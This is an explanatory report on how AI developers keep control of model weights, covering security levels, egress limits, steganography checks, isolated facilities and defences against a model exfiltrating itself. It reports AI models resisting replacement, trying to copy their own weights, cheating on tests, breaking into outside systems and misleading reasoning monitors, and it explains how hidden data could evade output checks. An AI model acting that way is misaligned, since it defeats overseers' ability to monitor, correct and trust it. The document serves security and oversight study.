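Developers also give up some control voluntarily by letting other organisations run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services. Anthropic restored the model on its own services the day after the June controls ended and said it would re-enable access through the three cloud services as quickly as possible, so bringing the model back took more than one step.

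A model's retirement date can also differ between the services that offer it. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but left it available to software developers who connect to it directly. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, standard deployments of the model could run until 31 March, according to an anonymous answer on the support forum Microsoft Learn (2026), which is weak evidence for the exact date. A difference of a few weeks is unimportant for an ageing chatbot, but it would matter a great deal if a developer discovered a dangerous flaw and had to depend on each partner to act on it.

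Isolated government networks are a harder case. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network. Scientists there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories share the machine, and their work includes studying how plutonium ages. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights to Los Alamos that May in locked metal briefcases, with armed security (Keating 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

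If OpenAI found a flaw in o3, it could correct the copies on its own servers within days. To correct the copy on Venado, it would presumably have to ask the laboratory to install a new version, and someone would have to carry the file in. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy by watching how people used the model, but it is unlikely to see what weapons scientists type into Venado. A model that overpraised nuclear scientists' ideas could do some damage before anyone outside the laboratory heard about it.

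The Los Alamos copy is still not comparable to a stolen one. The laboratory knows who its users are, guards the machine heavily, has its own experts, and could delete the model if OpenAI asked. But OpenAI now has to ask, because it has agreed to give the US government part of the control over o3.

### Retiring a model without deleting it

A company can retire a model, meaning stop offering it, while keeping the weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o around the launch of GPT-5, then brought it back after some subscribers objected. By the time OpenAI retired it again, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Commercial pressure therefore limits a company's power to retire a model even when doing so is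 technically easy, and a company might hesitate longer over a flawed model that customers love.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises that the company will preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include that researchers can learn from old models and that some users are attached to them. The most speculative reason it gives is that models might have interests of their own.

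Anthropic also gives a safety reason for preserving weights: it hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights survive it. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no other option, it sometimes turned to what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned behaviours. It is still an open question whether a promise to preserve weights changes what a model does, and Anthropic also relies on training. The tests suggest that a developer may one day have to retire a model that resists.

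Old weights also have a more ordinary safety use. A developer that discovers a flaw in its current model can check old versions to find when the flaw first appeared, or go back to one without it. It can't do either if it has deleted every old version.

Anthropic calls preservation a small and low-cost step. That is true of storage, since fifty one-terabyte models would fit on a shelf of portable drives, but Anthropic doesn't discuss the cost of guarding them. Each preserved model is another target for theft, and the company has to protect it for as long as a thief could use it to do something that freely available models can't. For Opus 3, which dates from March 2024, that period is probably over. For Mythos 5 it could last years, especially in hacking and biology, where open-weight developers may hold back or fall behind. The promise about internally used models may also cover versions never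 released to the public, some of which could lack the usual safeguards.

The burden of protecting weights depends on what they are for. An encrypted drive in a vault, with no network connection, is a much harder target than a model that answers customers all day, but nobody can study or use the model without taking it out. A developer that wants to be sure of never losing the weights must also guard backups and spare keys. Anthropic keeps Opus 3 on a live service, accepting more exposure for a model that few thieves would want. Doing the same with Mythos 5 would be much less sensible while its hacking ability is still rare.

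A commitment to keep the weights for the company's lifetime also leaves open what happens to them afterward. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi notes that the models' fate is tied to Anthropic's and suggests that the company arrange for someone else to take over any weights that are still unsafe to release. Otherwise, a bankrupt AI company's weights might end up with its creditors, who would have little idea how to guard them and no staff to correct the models.

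### When the developer is the danger

Whether these powers are used well depends on the people who hold them. A company can make every copy of a model worse overnight as easily as it can improve them, and its customers would have trouble telling the difference.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme version of this worry. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems, perhaps the leaders of an AI company or of a government, might then need almost no one else's consent. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person while it behaves normally in every test.

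The sycophancy episode makes the second idea easier to believe. OpenAI's standard tests missed a flaw that nobody had tried to hide, and the company shipped the model despite the doubts of some of its own testers. An insider who wanted a model to favour them, and who knew the tests, could make the change much harder to detect. A secret loyalty in a widely used model would then reach all of its users at once, through the same channel as a legitimate update.

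If only the developer can cut off access to a model, governments can also pressure it to do so. In the June dispute, the legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also questions whether answering a user's prompt exports anything, because the user never sees the weights. Anthropic complied anyway. The department later lifted the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them. Spencer Fane notes that the department set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

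Earlier in the year, Bove reports, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Governments also want to use these models. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, relays a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking.

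Ordering a company to switch off a model is very different from ordering it to tamper with one, and there is no sign that officials asked Anthropic to alter the weights. The closest example is the new classifier, which Anthropic built while working closely with the government. The models became available again soon afterwards. That change was public and probably harmless, but a government with the same leverage could ask for a secret one.

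Weaker security wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely, because a state that stole the model would use it in secret, adding a second concentration of power to the first. The serious alternative is open release. Blumenthal and Hawley criticized Meta but acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities and keep a few corporations from dominating the field. However, nobody can correct the copies after release, so the choice depends on how dangerous the particular model is.

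Good security can also make tampering harder. A developer that stops employees from reading out the weights on their own can also stop them from changing the weights on their own, and can keep a record of every change. This works well against a rogue engineer but much less well against the chief executive, who appoints the people who approve the changes.

To address that problem, Davidson and colleagues want checks from outside the company, including clear rules against using AI to seize power and audits that search models for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, so that no single group has them to itself. But an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would probably need white-box access, which a developer with tight security is reluctant to give. Anthropic also asked for checks on the government. In a statement on 12 June, it accepted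 that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law. The company had obvious reasons to say so that evening, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

One reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who abuse their control of an AI to attempt a coup could lose that control. They would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily have other humans check on it. If the AI were misaligned, it would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

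## How are weights protected, and which attackers does each level stop?

A developer keeps full control of a model only while it holds every copy, and attackers have many ways to steal one. RAND counted 38 methods in its 2024 report, after interviewing about thirty specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used the method against real systems or, failing that, if enough of the specialists vouched for it.

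RAND sorts attack methods into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security: attackers run their own code on the company's machines, misuse an employee's login, break the system that checks logins, or get around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a badly guarded server. A fifth covers weaknesses peculiar to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software, and includes distillation. The other four are eavesdropping (some equipment leaks readable radio signals), physical entry (from smuggling in a small device to an armed raid), tampering with suppliers, and recruiting people through bribery, blackmail or a planted job candidate. Some of these attacks can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

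Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success through each of eight categories and a 50% chance through bribery. If the chances are independent, the attacker's overall chance is

1 − (0.99^8 × 0.5)

or about 54%. A company that closed the first eight routes completely would only bring it down to 50%.

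RAND also had the specialists score how feasible each attack method was for five grades of attacker. They judged eight methods probably infeasible for anyone below the level of a capable state, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those methods. The specialists agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, whose operations mostly stay secret.

### Five levels for five grades of attacker

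RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, then lists the measures it considers the minimum needed. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training |
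| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, restricted software for using the weights, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, vetting of investors |
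| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers only |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A firm could therefore do everything on the SL2 list and still lose its model to one angry engineer. At SL3, a developer starts to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. It must also monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

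The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, both cover attacks by states, but SL5 attacks take far more effort. RAND estimates that the leading states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. It says that a system at the lower levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

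The higher levels rely heavily on redundancy. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped 90% of attempts, one in 100 would get through two layers, one in 10,000 through four, and one in 100 million through eight. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off several of them, and then the extra layers add much less protection.

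SL1 and SL2 deserve more trust than SL4 and SL5, because the specialists largely agreed about the lower two levels but disagreed fundamentally about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are its best compromise between those views, so a company that implemented every measure on them would still not know that it was safe.

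### Fewer copies, fewer people and a second signature

The cheapest way to protect weights is to limit how many copies exist and where they are stored, because every copy needs equally strong protection. At SL2, a developer tracks all copies and keeps them off laptops. At SL3, it moves them into centrally managed storage. Researchers can then no longer load a model onto whichever machine is free, and have to wait for time on approved ones.

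The number of people with access to the weights was one of the most disputed subjects in RAND's interviews. Some specialists insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut that number to perhaps a few dozen or fewer. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

RAND proposes letting most staff use the weights without being able to read them. The company gives these staff a software interface that runs the model and returns results but cannot output the weight file. This works well for routine jobs, such as testing which of two versions of a model writes better code, but less well for new research, because the interface allows only operations planned in advance. A researcher with an unusual idea has to request a new function and wait for a security review.

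Some employees still need direct access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's safeguards for this access, which were among more than 100 new controls it introduced around the launch of Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker who has taken over one employee's account would still need a colleague to approve the request.

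Requiring a second person's approval is less effective when two people work together or a busy colleague approves everything. Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights, or states that target the company specifically. For honest staff, the requirement mostly causes delay, which is worst when something breaks at night and the approver is asleep.

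An attacker who can change the software that runs next to the weights may not need permission to read them. Anthropic therefore lets only approved programs run on company devices. It also requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, cryptographic signatures that show who made each change, and a named team responsible for the most critical parts. To save time, it has Claude help review routine changes. Anthropic says these measures have not significantly slowed its engineers, though it gives no measurements. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks.

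### Thirteen minutes or a thousand days

An egress limit caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the model's size. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, an attacker could copy the whole model in about 13 minutes. If outbound data is capped at one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days.

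That is nearly three years, and by then the model would be badly out of date. An egress limit only has to make theft take longer than the model stays valuable, or long enough for somebody to notice. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a delay of a year or two removes most of the reason to steal, except for abilities that open developers hold back.

A thief content with a compressed copy at half a byte per weight would need only 500 days instead of 1,000. More importantly, the cap has to apply to all the machines together. If each of 10,000 servers could send out one gigabyte a day, an attacker who controlled all of them could send out the model in about two and a half hours. The company also needs guards and locked racks, because the limit applies only to the network.

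At SL4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware, because an attacker who has taken over the company's software could raise a limit set there. In 2025, Anthropic described its egress controls as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It hoped to lower the limits over time until it would very probably catch a theft before the thief had finished. The work had already helped the company learn how data was leaving its systems, which it had to know before it could restrict the flow.

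RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about egress limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Who is right probably depends on the kind of work. Reading a model's answers all day uses only a few megabytes, but moving saved versions of a model between data centres, or exporting recordings of its internal activity to study elsewhere, can require terabytes and would hit the limit at once.

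### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An egress limit is much harder to apply to the machines that serve customers. At an average of two kilobytes per message, a limit of one gigabyte a day allows 500,000 messages, far too few for a popular service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day. A limit high enough for that traffic would also let an attacker copy out a one-terabyte model in a day.

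The attacker would have to disguise the weights as answers. Hiding data inside innocent-looking material is called steganography, and a language model's output leaves plenty of room for it because a sentence can usually continue in several natural ways, and the choice between them can carry information. A filter can catch long strings of digits or obvious gibberish, but it has little chance of catching fluent text in which the word choices form a code.

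Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's choice of tokens. A model picks each token using random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens again. In their design, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model. If an answer contains tokens that the trusted copy would not have picked, the security team investigates.

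Recomputing an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the checking server already has the finished answer and can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, 460 randomly chosen messages would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99^460 is about 0.99.

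Even without tampering, reruns don't always match. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which changes with how busy the server is. Occasionally the difference changes which token the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, where conditions were steadier, the figure was 99.8%.

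The checker has to accept these honest variations, so they are the only place left for an attacker to hide anything. At each position in the text,

hidden bits ≤ log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

An attacker who can choose freely among 65,536 tokens can hide 16 bits in each one. If the checker accepts only one token, the attacker can hide nothing, and if it accepts two, the attacker can hide one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of positions were real branching points. If each of those allowed two tokens, the attacker could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, about 0.125% of the 16 bits possible without a checker.

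They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the checker left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest tokens. On the service with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, an attacker could hide at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

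This is a strong result if it holds for frontier models, which are far larger. The 0.5% is an upper limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated from honest answers, and most attackers would probably achieve much less. But they did not test the system against a determined attacker, who might find prompts that produce many more branching points. The method also assumes that the attacker controls the machines running the model but cannot reach the logs, the seeds or the checking server, or signal in some other way, such as through the timing of messages.

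The checker only raises an alarm. On a busy service, even a very low error rate would wrongly flag many tokens every day, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation. Researchers would hardly notice the system, but whenever the engineers who run the service found a faster way to produce tokens, they would have to make sure that the checking server could still reproduce the results. The checks would also reveal ordinary bugs.

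### Encryption while the chips are working

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but not while the model runs. The chip must decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. This is a serious problem for developers that rent computers from cloud companies.

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights even from the operator of the machine that runs them. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer's system releases the key only after the hardware proves, using a secret its manufacturer built in, that it is genuine and running approved software. If someone has tampered with the software, the proof fails and the system withholds the key. Otherwise, the hardware decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the operator cannot read.

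RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 RAND did not consider the technology ready for everyday use. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted still listed it as work to be done, ranking it fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. They ranked a more ambitious device, a tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights, eighth.

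Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that confidential computing on Nvidia's current chips controls who may read the graphics chip's memory but doesn't encrypt what is in it. The chip reads the weights for every token, and decrypting them each time would slow it down far too much. Someone with physical access to the hardware might therefore still recover the weights. Jain and colleagues are promoting their own software defence against this, so they have a reason to emphasise the limitation, but it is real.

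They also report that confidential computing adds roughly 10–20% to response times, and that most models run without it. Researchers can tolerate that delay. Harder debugging is probably a greater nuisance, since engineers often find faults by inspecting a machine's memory, which confidential computing prevents.

### A building with no connection to the outside

A developer can also disconnect the machines altogether. The task force on data-centre security that Thiergart co-leads has written the first draft of an SL5 standard based on this idea, with help from security staff at the leading AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend several years and up to $1 billion.

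The draft is only version 0.1, and it covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what this would cost.

The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet, where researchers do most of their work. It can include several sites joined by encrypted links, and traffic on each link must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in case one has a flaw. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", the machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and hardware limits how much data can leave it, even to the outer zone. The draft doesn't specify the limit,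 because it depends on the size of the model.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Metal enclosures around the computers in the enclaves block radio signals. The company holds data from outside in a separate area while screening it for material designed to manipulate AI models, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

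Researchers would have to work very differently, because the draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. They could not type a line, look at the result and adjust it. Someone who now tries twenty small changes in an afternoon would need twenty working hours if testing and signing took an hour each time (an invented figure that may be too low). To reduce this burden, Thiergart and colleagues let experiments run in the outer zone without full review if they don't need direct access to the weights. Work that does need it, including training and the study of a model's internal workings, has to take place in the enclave.

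Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the draft forbids network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest synchronising a training run once a day this way, but call the idea speculative. People with higher clearance would also have to report foreign contacts and tell the company about their travel, and the most trusted would accept restrictions on where they could work afterwards. Under RAND's own SL5 list, engineers also may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

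No company can meet some of the requirements alone. The draft requires AI chips that can shut out the computer they are plugged into, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that protection still depends partly on the main processor. Manufacturers take years to design such features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask now. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and suggest that governments may have to help.

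The biggest drawback is that a company could not sell access to such a model over the internet, because nothing on an SL5 network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because their design is meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using the model internally than from selling access. The design would suit the unreleased models that found flaws in widely used cryptography. But a company could no longer use it once it offered a model to the public, because it would have to put copies on machines that strangers can reach. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it called for more research on protecting models in public use.

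### Ideas small enough to memorise

Most of these defences do little to protect the knowledge used to build the model, such as its architecture and the tricks that made training efficient. This knowledge is compact and many employees need it, so RAND left architecture out of its recommendations.

Limits on outgoing data delay the theft of weights far more than the theft of code and notes. The cap of one gigabyte a day that would hold back the weights for 1,000 days would let ten megabytes, enough for several thousand pages of code and notes, out in less than 15 minutes. If a service checks its answers as Rinberg and colleagues propose, at most 5 gigabytes of hidden data can get out a day, but ten megabytes could still take as little as three minutes. An engineer who changes jobs can also take what they know without using a network connection.

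Encryption in use doesn't help much either. A company can run a model without letting anyone see the weights, but researchers have to understand the methods to improve them. The company can only limit how many people know the methods, by dividing staff into groups that may not discuss their work with one another. RAND's specialists disagreed most about such measures, which damage productivity, collaboration and a company's culture, and lead researchers to repeat mistakes other teams have already made.

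Thiergart and colleagues include research secrets among the things SL5 should protect. This is one reason their isolated network covers the researchers' offices as well as the machines that store the weights.

Most criminals could not afford to train a frontier model with stolen methods, but a state or a large competitor could. Stealing the methods could therefore give a hostile group dangerous abilities even if no one stole the weights. It would not weaken the developer's control over its own model, because the thief would have trained a different one. Weight security can therefore preserve a developer's ability to correct its model even when it fails to keep the model's abilities from a rival state.

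## Do defences against theft also work against the model itself?

A misaligned model, like a human thief, might try to copy its weights out of the developer's systems, for example because the developer was about to retrain it. Platformer describes a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 had reason to think that a hostile actor would retrain it, and tried to steal and back up its own weights. If defences against theft work as well against a model as against people, the same spending protects against both misuse and misalignment.

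### An insider that cannot carry a drive

A model used inside the company that developed it has legitimate access that it could abuse, as a human insider could. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. In April, Anthropic staff were using the model for research, model training, security and safeguards. It occasionally had fairly sensitive access but could not manage anyone's permissions. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

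A company also cannot assume that its models will behave well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

A running model would need access to the weights file to copy its own weights, just as a person would, because it uses the weights in every calculation but has no way to read them off. Unlike a human insider, it also can't physically carry out a drive. However, a company may run a great many copies of a model at once, and a flaw in the weights is present in all of them.

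### Which defences still work

An egress limit caps outgoing data regardless of who or what sends it, so it should work against a model too. It may work better against a model than against a human thief, because a model can't bypass the limit with a pocket drive unless it persuades a person to carry one out. However, a model that maintains the company's network software might loosen a limit set in that software, which is another reason to build the limit into hardware, as RAND recommends.

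Requiring a second person's approval also works against the model itself, provided the approver is human. Approval by another copy of the same model would add very little protection. Both humans and Claude still review the code in Anthropic's shared codebases, but some research code never goes through that review. Reviewers will probably also become less careful as models write more of the code they review.

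Logging should be more useful against a model than against a person, because a model usually writes out its reasoning before it acts and the company can keep the text. But the text helps only if a person or a monitoring system reads it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary summarising a document from the company, lists how much internal traffic Anthropic was checking. One monitoring model checked all the reasoning from common agent tools. Another, which was also given the instructions, checked 25% of the consequential actions in common coding tools but only 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools.

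Suppose a model's misconduct shows up in ten exchanges, and a monitor reads a randomly chosen share r of all exchanges. The chance that it reads at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − r)^10

or 94% when r is 25%, and 2% when r is 0.2%. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that most worried Anthropic that summer all fell in the 0.2% category.

Defences that keep strangers out help much less. Hardware keys, approved devices and approved network locations establish that a request comes from somebody with permission, and the model has permission. A list of approved programs is a weak barrier to a model that writes the programs. The check that Rinberg and colleagues propose, in which a trusted copy of the model recomputes answers to look for hidden data, would catch a hacker who tampered with the output. It would miss a model that hid a message in its own wording, because the trusted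 copy would choose the same words. (To smuggle out its weights this way, the model would first have to get the file into its prompts, which would be far more conspicuous.)

Anthropic's security standard does not cover employees who can reach the systems that process weights, so it would not cover a model that could reach them either.

Models even help run the defences. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it runs tests and training tasks. Partly for that reason, Anthropic thought the model would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out, as long as it had not consistently held back what it found. That is a big assumption to make about a model whose trustworthiness is in question. Using a different model as the checker helps, but Anthropic's monitors are other Claude models, which may share some of the same faults.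 Giving up AI help altogether would probably be worse, since attackers have it too.

### Leaving the company or hiding inside it

A model can also escape supervision without its weights leaving the developer's machines, which is called a rogue internal deployment. The model might start another complete copy of itself on the company's chips or set up a specially privileged connection to a copy that is already running. Anthropic (2025) has assessed rogue internal deployment separately from self-exfiltration since a pilot report in October 2025.

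Neither version triggers an egress limit, because nothing leaves. Strict control over who may load the weights would make an extra copy harder to start, but it would do very little to stop the privileged connection, which uses a copy the company itself loaded. To detect that connection, the company needs to know what all its chips are doing and who started each agent.

An accident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how easily a developer can lack this knowledge. According to the August commentary, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor monitoring the employee's AI use. Because of some old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Nobody discovered the agents until one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent was trying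 to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Controls introduced since would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

Those agents were not hiding from anyone, and a model that was hiding would presumably avoid deleting its neighbours' work.

A rogue internal deployment is easier to end than a self-exfiltration, since the developer can switch off its own machines once it discovers the deployment. Until then, the model runs close to the company's code, training data and safety research, and it could use the time to prepare a theft of the weights.

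### Anthropic's ratings before the summer

Anthropic published assessments of both routes in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and for Mythos Preview in April. For each route, it listed its reasons for thinking the risk was low and graded how much each one helped.

| Route | What reduces the risk | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | The model is unlikely to want to | Moderate | Moderate |
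| Self-exfiltration | Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration | An escaped model could do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Security on the weights | Weak | Weak (with other blocking measures and monitoring) |
| Self-exfiltration | The model would struggle to fund itself | Weak | Not listed |
| Rogue deployment | The model is unlikely to start one | Moderate | Weak |
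| Rogue deployment | The model is unlikely to use one for harm | Not listed | Moderate |
| Rogue deployment | Monitoring and code review | Weak | Weak |
| Rogue deployment | Staff would notice missing chips or odd traffic | Weak | Weak |

Security on the weights is rated "weak" for self-exfiltration and isn't listed for rogue deployment. In April, Anthropic thought its theft defences, together with sandboxes and monitors, made any one attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed". That is a modest assessment, given how much Anthropic had tightened its security a year earlier.

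The stronger reasons concern the model's character and abilities. Anthropic had found no hidden goals that would lead Mythos Preview to try to run on its own. It also expected that a model planning an escape would reveal the plan in its written reasoning, and thought that sustaining an outside operation was near or beyond the model's abilities. But Anthropic could imagine Mythos Preview starting a rogue deployment for a mundane reason, such as avoiding a usage limit to finish a task.

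Anthropic also argued that a model that misbehaved would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances. If a model has n opportunities and takes each with probability p, the chance that it attacks exactly once is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

Whatever value of p the model chooses, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37% when n is large, so the model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. But that result includes models that never attack. Among models that average one attack (p = 1/n) and do attack, about 58% attack only once, and the share is higher for models that attack more rarely. A second chance to notice an attack also helps much less once the weights have been stolen. Anthropic therefore relies on this argument only for harms it can recover from.

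The monitors worked fairly well but inconsistently. Anthropic added five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic that its first monitor had flagged, and the next stage of filtering forwarded four of them.

### What happened in July and August 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the worst of the summer's incidents, which began at the company in May. Agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet from machines that should have had no connection. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but its importance was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with an outage the agents caused on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests, and within days the agents had reached the internet again.

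The agents were trying to cheat, and most of their discussions were about the 198 tasks in an 898-task test that OpenAI's models had never solved. From 10 July they looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Their efforts had not improved their scores by the time a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop them. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

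OpenAI's account doesn't report any weights leaving the company, though it doesn't explicitly rule it out. The episode looks much more like a rogue internal deployment than a self-exfiltration. The agents worked unsupervised on OpenAI's machines for weeks, pooling computing power from separate tests. One difference from a rogue deployment is that OpenAI had started the test runs itself, with reduced safeguards, so the agents did not need to launch hidden copies.

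OpenAI had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment that had internet access by mistake, although Claude's instructions said it had none. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped when it concluded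 that the target was real.

Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in these cases, and that the test machines had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. The lack of access makes the result less reassuring, because a model that can't reach its weights can't show whether it would take them.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and took a more serious view of the other three. It had first called them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck,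 since it continued in most reruns.

The most worrying result for monitoring was that Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's talk of a simulation misled them too. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

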